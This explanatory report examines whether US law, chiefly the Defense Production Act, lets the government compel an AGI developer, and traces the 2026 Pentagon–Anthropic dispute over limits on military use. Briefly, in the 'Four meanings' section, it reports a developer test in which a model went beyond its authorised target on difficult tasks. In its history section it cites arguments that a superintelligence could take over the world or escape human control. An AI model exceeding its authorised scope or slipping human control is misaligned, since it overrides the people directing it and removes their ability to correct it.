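# Can a government compel the developer of an AGI, and would an American AGI extend the Western order?

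## What is being asked, and what does a reader need to know first?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. The companies closest to building one are private and mostly American, which raises two political questions. The first is whether a government could still make the developer of such a system obey it. The second is whether an American AGI would strengthen the international order that the United States and its allies lead, or whether the race to build it would bring instability and a greater risk of nuclear war.

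Whether an American AGI would extend the Western order depends on who can direct it, and therefore on whether the US government can compel its developer. If the government can, the AGI's effect abroad depends largely on what the government wants, which can change with an election. Otherwise, it depends on the people who run the company and the limits they have built into the system. It is also possible that nobody can direct the system reliably. The problem became real in 2026, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to drop limits on what the military could do with them.

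### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. The charter of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this wording doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many make up "most". Surveys of AI experts have often used the term "high-level machine intelligence" instead, which only requires a system to match a typical human in most professions. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) leaves out economic value and compares a system with human cognition across ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk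 of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) use the most competent humans as the standard.

One system can therefore qualify as AGI under one definition and fail under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) centers on this problem and gives an example from 2023, when a research team claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. Critics and supporters largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence.

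After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, people disagreed about whether it was AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a news conference that people might look back and place AGI's creation at "about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI did not formally make that claim in its launch materials. Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation that puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, because the test environments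 have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world.

No agreed test would settle such a case. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd's introduction to a research programme at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, describes an "unknown, potentially unknowable threshold". A law or treaty that took effect "when AGI arrives" would therefore have no agreed trigger. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) also observes that many definitions of AGI come from the companies that sell the models.

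Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every field. There is no agreed test for it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that such a system might be roughly as far beyond a person as a person is beyond a frog. In the usual account, it could arise through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research, each generation builds a better successor, and progress speeds up. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement, production and everyday use, which would slow the economic effects however fast research advanced.

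The distinction between AGI and superintelligence matters here because many of the boldest claims about world order concern superintelligence. A country with millions of copies of an AGI as capable as a skilled professional would have a large economic and military asset, but it is much less clear whether it could also dictate to every rival.

### What a developer controls

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Its most portable asset is its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them private and sell access over the internet. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba, none of which customers can download.

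Running and training models also takes compute (chips, data centres and electricity), much of which developers rent. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing shows $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. The newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. A government could therefore also put pressure on such a developer through its landlords and suppliers. Staff are harder to requisition, and the weights do not include the staff's knowledge of how to repair the model or train the next one.

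Finally, the developer can use both contracts and training to limit what its models do. Usage restrictions are contract terms that forbid certain uses. Trained-in limits are refusals that the developer trains into the model, and they remain when the contract changes. So a government that wins an argument over a contract may still find that the model refuses the task until somebody retrains it.

Developers can also vary the safeguards by customer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both from November 2026, are the same underlying model. Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has approved, for example through its verification programmes. The capabilities a government could get from a developer therefore depend partly on which version it receives.

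### Four meanings of "American AGI"

The phrase "American AGI" conflates legal domicile, share ownership, day-to-day control and the behaviour produced by training. Anthropic's listing papers make it possible to consider them separately for that company.

A company's legal domicile is the place whose law created it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Delaware as the company's state of incorporation and San Francisco as its address. That makes the company subject to American courts and agencies, but it does not determine who profits from it or who makes its decisions.

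Shareholders supply capital and own a claim on the profits. They may live anywhere and may have little say. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes a structure in which the ordinary Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so an investor who bought all of them would still hold a minority of the votes.

A small group controls Anthropic. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share that carries the other 50.1%, and each remaining founder has one vote on how to use it. Two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, run the company as chief executive and president. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes the majority of the board, and its trustees are supposed to be independent experts in fields such as AI safety and national security. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders, together with employees, can overrule the trust,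 and that the trust will take charge once enough founders have left. If he is right, an official who wants Anthropic to change course has to persuade or compel perhaps a dozen people, and who those people are will change over time.

A company can be American in domicile, ownership and management and still produce a model that does something none of its managers asked for. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorised target when they faced a difficult or impossible task. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, did so 48% of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the successor model solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what the user wanted, and he judges it "pretty misaligned". One commentator's verdict and a single test designed by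 the developer are both weak evidence about a model, and neither shows that training reliably produces the behaviour the owner intended.

### The Western-aligned order

A Western-aligned order is a set of international rules, alliances and institutions led by the United States and allied democracies. It includes NATO, as well as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where those countries hold much of the voting power.

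Scholars dispute how liberal this order has been and how far its rules have bound the states that wrote them. The political scientist John Ikenberry argues that the leading power gave weaker states a reason to join by accepting limits on itself. John Mearsheimer, a realist, counters that the Western order of the Cold War was mainly a means of competing with the Soviet Union, and that a properly liberal order emerged only after 1990 and soon ran into trouble. Confidence in the order has also fallen outside the West. SLDinfo's *Competitive Coexistence in a Fractured World Order* (2026), a defence commentary, partly blames the financial crisis of 2008–2009, a catastrophe attributed to the United States whose costs fell on everyone. Mitre and Predd also assume that the postwar consensus is eroding.

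This dispute affects what it would mean for AGI to "extend" the order. An AGI could add to American power while reducing America's need for allies, trade partners and common rules. People who think the order has always rested on American power would call that an extension, while those who think it rests on mutual restraint would call it the end of the order.

### The state of things in late 2026

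Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, led the field in November 2026, ahead of Chinese developers such as Alibaba. In late October Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines many tests into one index, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57, Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 50 and the best model in its open-weight category at 46. All three American companies then released new flagships within ten days. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 topped the index at 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of professional tasks, so the ranking depends on the test. The systems are very capable but still uneven. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2, coordinating more than 1,000 copies of itself and other helper agents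 for eight days, wrote a working operating system from an empty folder. The same model scored only 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. No body has certified any of these systems as AGI, and none has recognised authority to do so.

### How the idea developed

Much of the modern argument about world order comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that the first project to reach superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all rivals. Whether such a lead is attainable is still disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite Bostrom among the writers who think that reaching superintelligence first could let "a state or non-state actor" take over the world. The holder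 of that lead could therefore be a company, in which case a government's ability to compel the developer could determine who rules.

Ten years later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, turned the idea into a case for a national programme. In his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage", that China was still in the race, and that "the free world must prevail". He also wrote that no startup could handle superintelligence and predicted that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". His essay therefore answers both questions together, because in it the American state takes charge of the technology and the free world survives as a result.

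Either half could be wrong even if the other is right. Washington might take control and use the system for narrower ends than defending the free world, or a private developer might keep control and support that cause voluntarily. The timetable is also open to doubt. Kannegieter (2024), reviewing Aschenbrenner's essay for the legal site Lawfare, objected that its claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed much closer scrutiny. The years he named for a government project have not yet arrived.

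US officials now also describe AI development as a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and by September 2026 President Trump had declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who collect these statements, think racing is a mistake. They argue that at most one side can win, and it may not be the United States; that the race could start a war; and that humans could lose control of the winning system. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American race might provoke it into starting.

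## What can United States law force an AI developer to do?

The US government's strongest legal tool for compelling an AI developer is probably the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 to mobilise American industry for the Korean War. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. The act clearly lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a developer's other customers. It is less clear that the government could use the act to remove a developer's usage restrictions, and its case for making the developer retrain the model or hand over the weights is weaker still.

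### How the Defense Production Act works

Three parts of the act remain law. Title I lets the president compel companies to do defence work, Title III lets him pay them to expand production, and Title VII contains general provisions, including a power to gather information. The compulsory powers are in section 4511 of title 50 of the US Code.

The power agencies use most is the priority order, which lets the president require a company to perform a defence contract before any of its other contracts. Agencies regularly issue these orders, including for software and IT services, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor's analysis for Lawfare. If a developer had too few chips to answer every request at once, a priority order would put the government's requests first.

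Section 4511 also lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts by anyone he finds capable of performing them, so a company can't simply refuse the government as a customer.

The broadest power is allocation, which lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used it to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. The Trump and Biden administrations both used Title I to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used allocation since Korea. Judges have therefore had few chances to decide how far the power extends.

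Title I also has a scarcity test, which requires the president to find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this test as a condition on using Title I in general, but section 4511(b) applies it only to controlling "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". On that wording, an order to serve one agency would not need the findings. An order that took up most of a leading developer's capacity might need them, and a government that wanted to run an AGI at scale could well want that much.

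A company that wilfully disobeys an order commits a crime, but the maximum fine is only $10,000, and individuals face up to a year in prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, which is probably the greater threat to a large company because the penalties for defying a judge can escalate. Rozenshtein expects that a developer would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which can happen within days.

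Title VII is much milder. In October 2023, President Biden used its information-gathering power in Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report on their training of very large models, the results of safety tests, and who held the weights and how they protected them. The main threshold for reporting was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it remains a useful precedent for the government because it makes it harder for a developer to argue that the DPA doesn't cover AI at all. However, the order only required companies to report on their models, which is very different from requiring them to supply those models on the government's terms.

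Recent presidents have mostly used the Defense Production Act to pay companies or bring them together. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline, from a $1 billion fund that Congress created in 2025. In June 2026, Trump invoked the act to arrange voluntary agreements among munitions makers, as CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing as Iran war intensifies concerns*. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". That expansion helps a government that wants to bring AI under the act, but it provides little precedent for forcing a company to change its product, because companies that receive subsidies generally want them.

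### Faster access and fewer restrictions

To see where the law becomes uncertain, suppose the Pentagon makes four increasingly intrusive demands of a developer that keeps its weights private. It wants faster access to the existing model, then the same model without usage restrictions, then a version retrained to remove the limits built in during training, and finally the weights.

The Commerce Department's regulation for priority orders, 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), affects all four. It lets a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or from a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". The department can override these default rules. But it can't give the president more power than the statute does, so if it overrode them, the dispute would be about what the statute allows.

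Faster access is the easy case because the government can rely on the plain text of the act and decades of routine use. The company already sells the model, so it can't argue that it doesn't supply the item. Its best argument is that it may lack the chips to deliver by the date the government wants, but under the same regulation it would then have to offer the earliest date it could meet. The government would probably win, but it would gain only priority over other customers. The company could still insist on its regular terms, including its usage restrictions.

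Suppose the Pentagon then asks for the same model without those restrictions, to use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The government would argue that the product hasn't changed, because the weights and capabilities are identical and only the contract is different. It could add that allocation "upon such conditions" as the president chooses must include conditions about use. If the company invoked the exception for orders that don't meet its regular terms, the Commerce Department could override that exception.

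The company would reply that its restrictions are part of the service. If it sells to nobody without them, it could say that an unrestricted model is an item it doesn't supply, and that the statute doesn't clearly let the president demand one. It could also object to the use of allocation, because the Commerce Department's own rules reserve that power for cases where priority orders can't secure enough supply or would badly disrupt the economy. A dispute about permitted uses isn't a shortage, and other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by February 2026, which makes it harder to argue that the government had no other supplier.

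A developer's treatment of other customers could also matter. The government could cite the looser safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos model for approved organisations as evidence that the company already adjusts its limits for trusted buyers. This argument is limited, because relaxing safeguards for a security researcher doesn't amount to offering a model for autonomous weapons.

Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the DPA applies to AI, told Rozenshtein's readers that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. That seems right if a court focuses on the statute's text, though it might be more sympathetic to the company if it focused on how presidents have used the power.

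### Retraining the model

If the model still refused the task under the new contract, the Pentagon might order the developer to retrain it. Engineers would have to prepare new training material, run the training and check that the model now complied without becoming unreliable in other ways.

The government's best argument is that the Defense Production Act covers services as well as goods. The act's definition of services includes the "development" of a critical technology item, and retraining a model could qualify. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have also interpreted the act as letting the government make companies accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make.

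The company would say that a retrained model is a new product. Compared with the previous demand, this one is a much better fit for the regulation's exception for items a company does not supply. Baker disagrees with the agencies' broad reading, arguing that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to make companies supply things they don't ordinarily supply.

The major questions doctrine strengthens that argument. Under it, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before they accept that the executive has a power of vast economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government can reply that the DPA is explicitly about directing the economy, so Congress authorised some compulsion. But this doesn't settle whether Congress authorised an order to rebuild a product. The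 government's case gets harder as its demands go further beyond priority access to an existing product.

The closest precedents are from 2015 and 2016, when the Justice Department asked courts to make Apple help investigators get into locked iPhones. It relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. In New York, a magistrate judge refused, concluding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". In California, another magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the security of a phone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. Apple challenged the order, and the government withdrew its request after someone else found a way into the phone.

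These cases don't firmly protect AI developers. No appeals court decided the central question, and the All Writs Act only fills gaps in other laws, whereas the DPA expressly grants a power to compel. Still, at least one judge was unwilling to infer a power to conscript a company's engineers. I think courts would probably be similarly reluctant with retraining, though they might defer more to the government during a major war.

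A developer could also invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. It could argue that deciding what its model will and won't do is an editorial choice, so forced retraining would make it express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that a social media company can engage in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. But the Court left open how this applies to algorithms that respond only to user behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether choices are expressive in the same way when a company leaves them to an AI system.

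The government would probably answer that it wants a working tool and isn't asking the company to endorse anything. It could cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that pressed universities to give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court rejected the argument that hosting recruiters forced law schools to speak in support of military policy. A model that helps choose targets inside a classified network may look more like equipment than like a newspaper, but training a model to give different moral advice to millions of users looks much closer to dictating speech. The strength of the First Amendment claim therefore depends on which limits the government wants removed and who will use the resulting model.

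### Handing over the weights

The last demand would make the government least dependent on the developer. With the weights and enough chips, the government could run the model itself and have its own staff try to retrain it.

The government could argue that the DPA's definition of materials includes products and some technical information related to their use. It could describe the order as a compulsory purchase of a copy. The developer would keep its own copy and could keep serving its customers. The government might add that the weights can leave the company's buildings under suitable security, since developers already put their models on rented servers.

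The company would answer that it sells access and has never sold the weights. This is a strong argument under 700.13(c), because the weights are then an item it doesn't supply. The regulation also has an exception for things a company makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. The government might dispute whether that covers weights used to serve paying customers, but the company could still rely on the main exception. A company that publishes its weights couldn't make this argument, but the government could then download them.

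The act's history also helps the company. The original DPA had a separate Title II that let the government requisition property. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let that title expire in 1953 while keeping Titles I, III and VII. If Title I already let the president take whatever he needed, Title II would have had little purpose. The government can distinguish a compulsory contract from a requisition, but the distinction is weak if the contract makes a company surrender its most valuable asset. Title I probably supports this demand the least of the four.

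A president might then claim that he didn't need a statute because the Constitution makes him commander in chief. The main obstacle would be *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he lacked the authority. The DPA's requisition power still existed then, but the government conceded that it hadn't met the conditions for using that power and called the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis.

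Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown* is the usual guide to such disputes. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. A developer would argue that an order to hand over weights belongs in the weakest category because Congress withdrew the requisition power. The president's lawyers would reply that Congress had no view about AI models in 1953 and has been silent since. Even if they were right, they would still have to show that the Constitution gives him the power. *Youngstown* doesn't stop Congress from granting it, though, and the Military Selective Service Act still lets the president take over plants that refuse certain military orders.

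The Fifth Amendment also limits the government by requiring it to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. That would help a developer claim payment for its weights, whose value depends heavily on rivals not having them. The developer probably couldn't use the amendment to keep the weights, because owners normally have to sue for money afterwards when a law authorises the taking. The compensation could still be large enough to deter the government, since a court would have to put a price on an AGI that may account for much of the company's future revenue.

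Losing in court might not matter much to an official who can get what he wants by threatening to use the act. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth only needed the threat to be credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. Legal uncertainty can help the government, because a company must weigh the cost of going to court even when it expects to win. But the uncertainty also gives a determined company a reason to refuse and let a judge decide.

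### Powers outside the act

Other federal laws can put pressure on a developer, mostly by forbidding things.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president his main emergency economic powers. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he can block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. He could use these powers to cut a developer off from certain foreign investors, customers or suppliers. The law doesn't give him a general power to make an American company build something or serve the Pentagon.

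Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or, in some cases, shares it with a foreign employee inside the United States. In January 2025, the department issued a rule that would have covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced it would rescind the rule. Controls like these could confine an American AGI to the United States and approved partners, but they could not make its developer give the government a copy.

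With the right warrant or foreign-intelligence order, surveillance law lets the government obtain a customer's stored conversations with a model and compel the company to give some technical help. This could reveal a great deal about what people use an AGI for, but it wouldn't entitle officials to direct what the AGI does.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order that an invention be kept secret when publishing a patent on it would harm national security. The inventor can seek compensation. These orders usually follow a patent application, so a developer that keeps its training methods as trade secrets may never be subject to one. Blocking publication also doesn't give the government a working copy of the invention.

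The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went much further by giving the federal government a monopoly over producing fissionable material and making a broad category of nuclear information secret, regardless of who had produced it. In 1954, Congress began letting private companies run reactors under licence. Congress could try something similar with AGI by closing part of the field to private work, then readmitting companies on conditions.

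But the nuclear model would be harder to apply to AI. By 1946 the government had built the bomb through its own programme, while private companies own today's frontier models and millions of people use them. Fissionable material is also rare and hard to produce, whereas AI developers rely on chips and research with many ordinary uses. An AI law might therefore focus on large data centres or on training above a certain size. It would still face constitutional challenges, especially if it banned scientists from publishing ideas they developed without government help.

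### An expiring law

The DPA has an expiry date. Congress has reauthorised it at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, but has occasionally let it lapse. After the latest lapse began in October 2025, Congress revived the act in November and extended it to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defence law then moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

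Congress later passed another extension. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September moves the expiry date to 11 December 2026 and makes no other change to the act. Trump signed the law the next day, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. The DPA was therefore in force at the start of December 2026, but would expire in less than two weeks unless Congress extended it again.

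A lapse in the act wouldn't free every company from existing compulsory orders. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies can't issue new priority-rated contracts during a lapse, but they can arguably still place rated orders under certain contracts that already carry a rating. A few sections of the act never expire, but section 4511, which contains the power to compel and allocate, does.

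Congress has considered larger changes to the Defense Production Act (DPA). The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would extend the law to September 2031 and let the government use Title I only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. As of August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The main changes that the Congressional Research Service describes concern emergencies, public health, minerals and the administration of funds, not AI.

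House members also tried to use the annual defence bill. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would limit control over civilian distribution to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days. A rival proposal from Representative Palmer of Alabama, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would only extend the act to 2031. The defence bill had not reached the Senate floor by late October, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

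The proposed emergency requirement could matter a great deal for AGI. Current law lets the president use Title I when he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence, but under the House bill he would first need one of the listed emergencies. He could declare a national emergency because of AGI, but he would have to do so publicly and defend the decision. The requirement would therefore make it harder to use Title I to threaten a developer over an ordinary contract dispute.

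### No duty that begins with AGI

No federal statute yet imposes a duty that begins when a system becomes AGI. If a developer built AGI in private, the DPA would not require it to announce this unless the government had already ordered it to report. Officials could use Title VII to ask, but they would need to know which company to ask and what evidence to request.

Biden's reporting order came closest to an automatic trigger. It used the amount of computation in training as a proxy for capability. Computation is easier to measure than general intelligence, and a company can estimate it before training begins. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold could miss a later, more capable system. A law based on capability would need an agreed test and somebody with the authority to apply it.

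Congress would also have to define the duty. It could require a developer to notify the government, admit inspectors, protect its model weights or accept government direction. These duties would transfer very different amounts of power, and a company might readily agree to notify the government but fight government direction. Until Congress chooses, a president who believes that a developer has built AGI will have to base his demands on laws written for other purposes.

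## What happened when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits?

The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic but never did. When the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models, the government instead excluded it as a "supply-chain risk" under two statutes. Anthropic sued over both designations. A federal judge in California struck down one in August 2026, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

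### The contract and the demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed, and the history it sets out is largely undisputed. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

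The usage policy for this work was looser than Anthropic's commercial policy. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision, but these two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them because it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or switch off a model running on the Pentagon's systems.

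In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to department-wide policy.

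Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. Amodei defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not have resolved his concern. He defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for a task where mistakes could be so grave. The Pentagon had a better answer to this second argument than to the first, because it tests each model before using it and could judge reliability for itself. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

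### From ultimatum to exclusion

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he also said that other vendors had never raised them, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the DPA to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too risky to use and the second that it was essential.

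Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it demanded.

The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a defence contractor from buying Claude for unrelated civilian work. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on commercial activity.

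The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department.

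### What each side says the dispute was about

Hegseth described the dispute as one about command, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In his memo, Michael made more specific charges, including that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operations and had questioned the use of its technology while military operations were under way.

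The evidence for these charges was thin. Michael later explained that the claim about an approval role referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025, where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a prohibition. The claim about questioning referred to a comment that an unnamed executive made to a software vendor. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

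Still, the idea of a phone call shows why the Pentagon was worried. Anthropic may have meant it as flexibility, but an officer who needs an exception within minutes can't wait for a company to decide. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

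Anthropic says that its limits reflected what it knew about its models, and that the government punished it for saying so publicly. Amodei told Michael that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations. But Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so its case wasn't purely technical. A more reliable Claude might therefore have settled the argument about weapons but not the one about surveillance.

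The disagreement over contract terms gives the Pentagon an ordinary reason to change suppliers, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

The Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's rivals for AI. Hours after it said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply it. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo published by the news site The Information. OpenAI had just taken his customer, so his verdict is weak evidence about the safeguards. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Several technology trade associations also filed in support.

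### Two statutes, two lawsuits

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers. Congress passed the older one, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because it feared attacks on military computer systems. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it "or otherwise subvert" it.

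The newer statute, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce" an unwanted function, extract data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. Much of the litigation depended on the differences between "adversary" and "any person", and between "subvert" and "manipulate".

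Challenges under the newer law go straight to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin blocked the government's actions while she considered the California case. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during the war with Iran.

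### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She read section 3252 as a law about covert acts, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in its product, but Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. She reasoned that if stubborn bargaining made a company an adversary, the statute would hardly limit the secretary.

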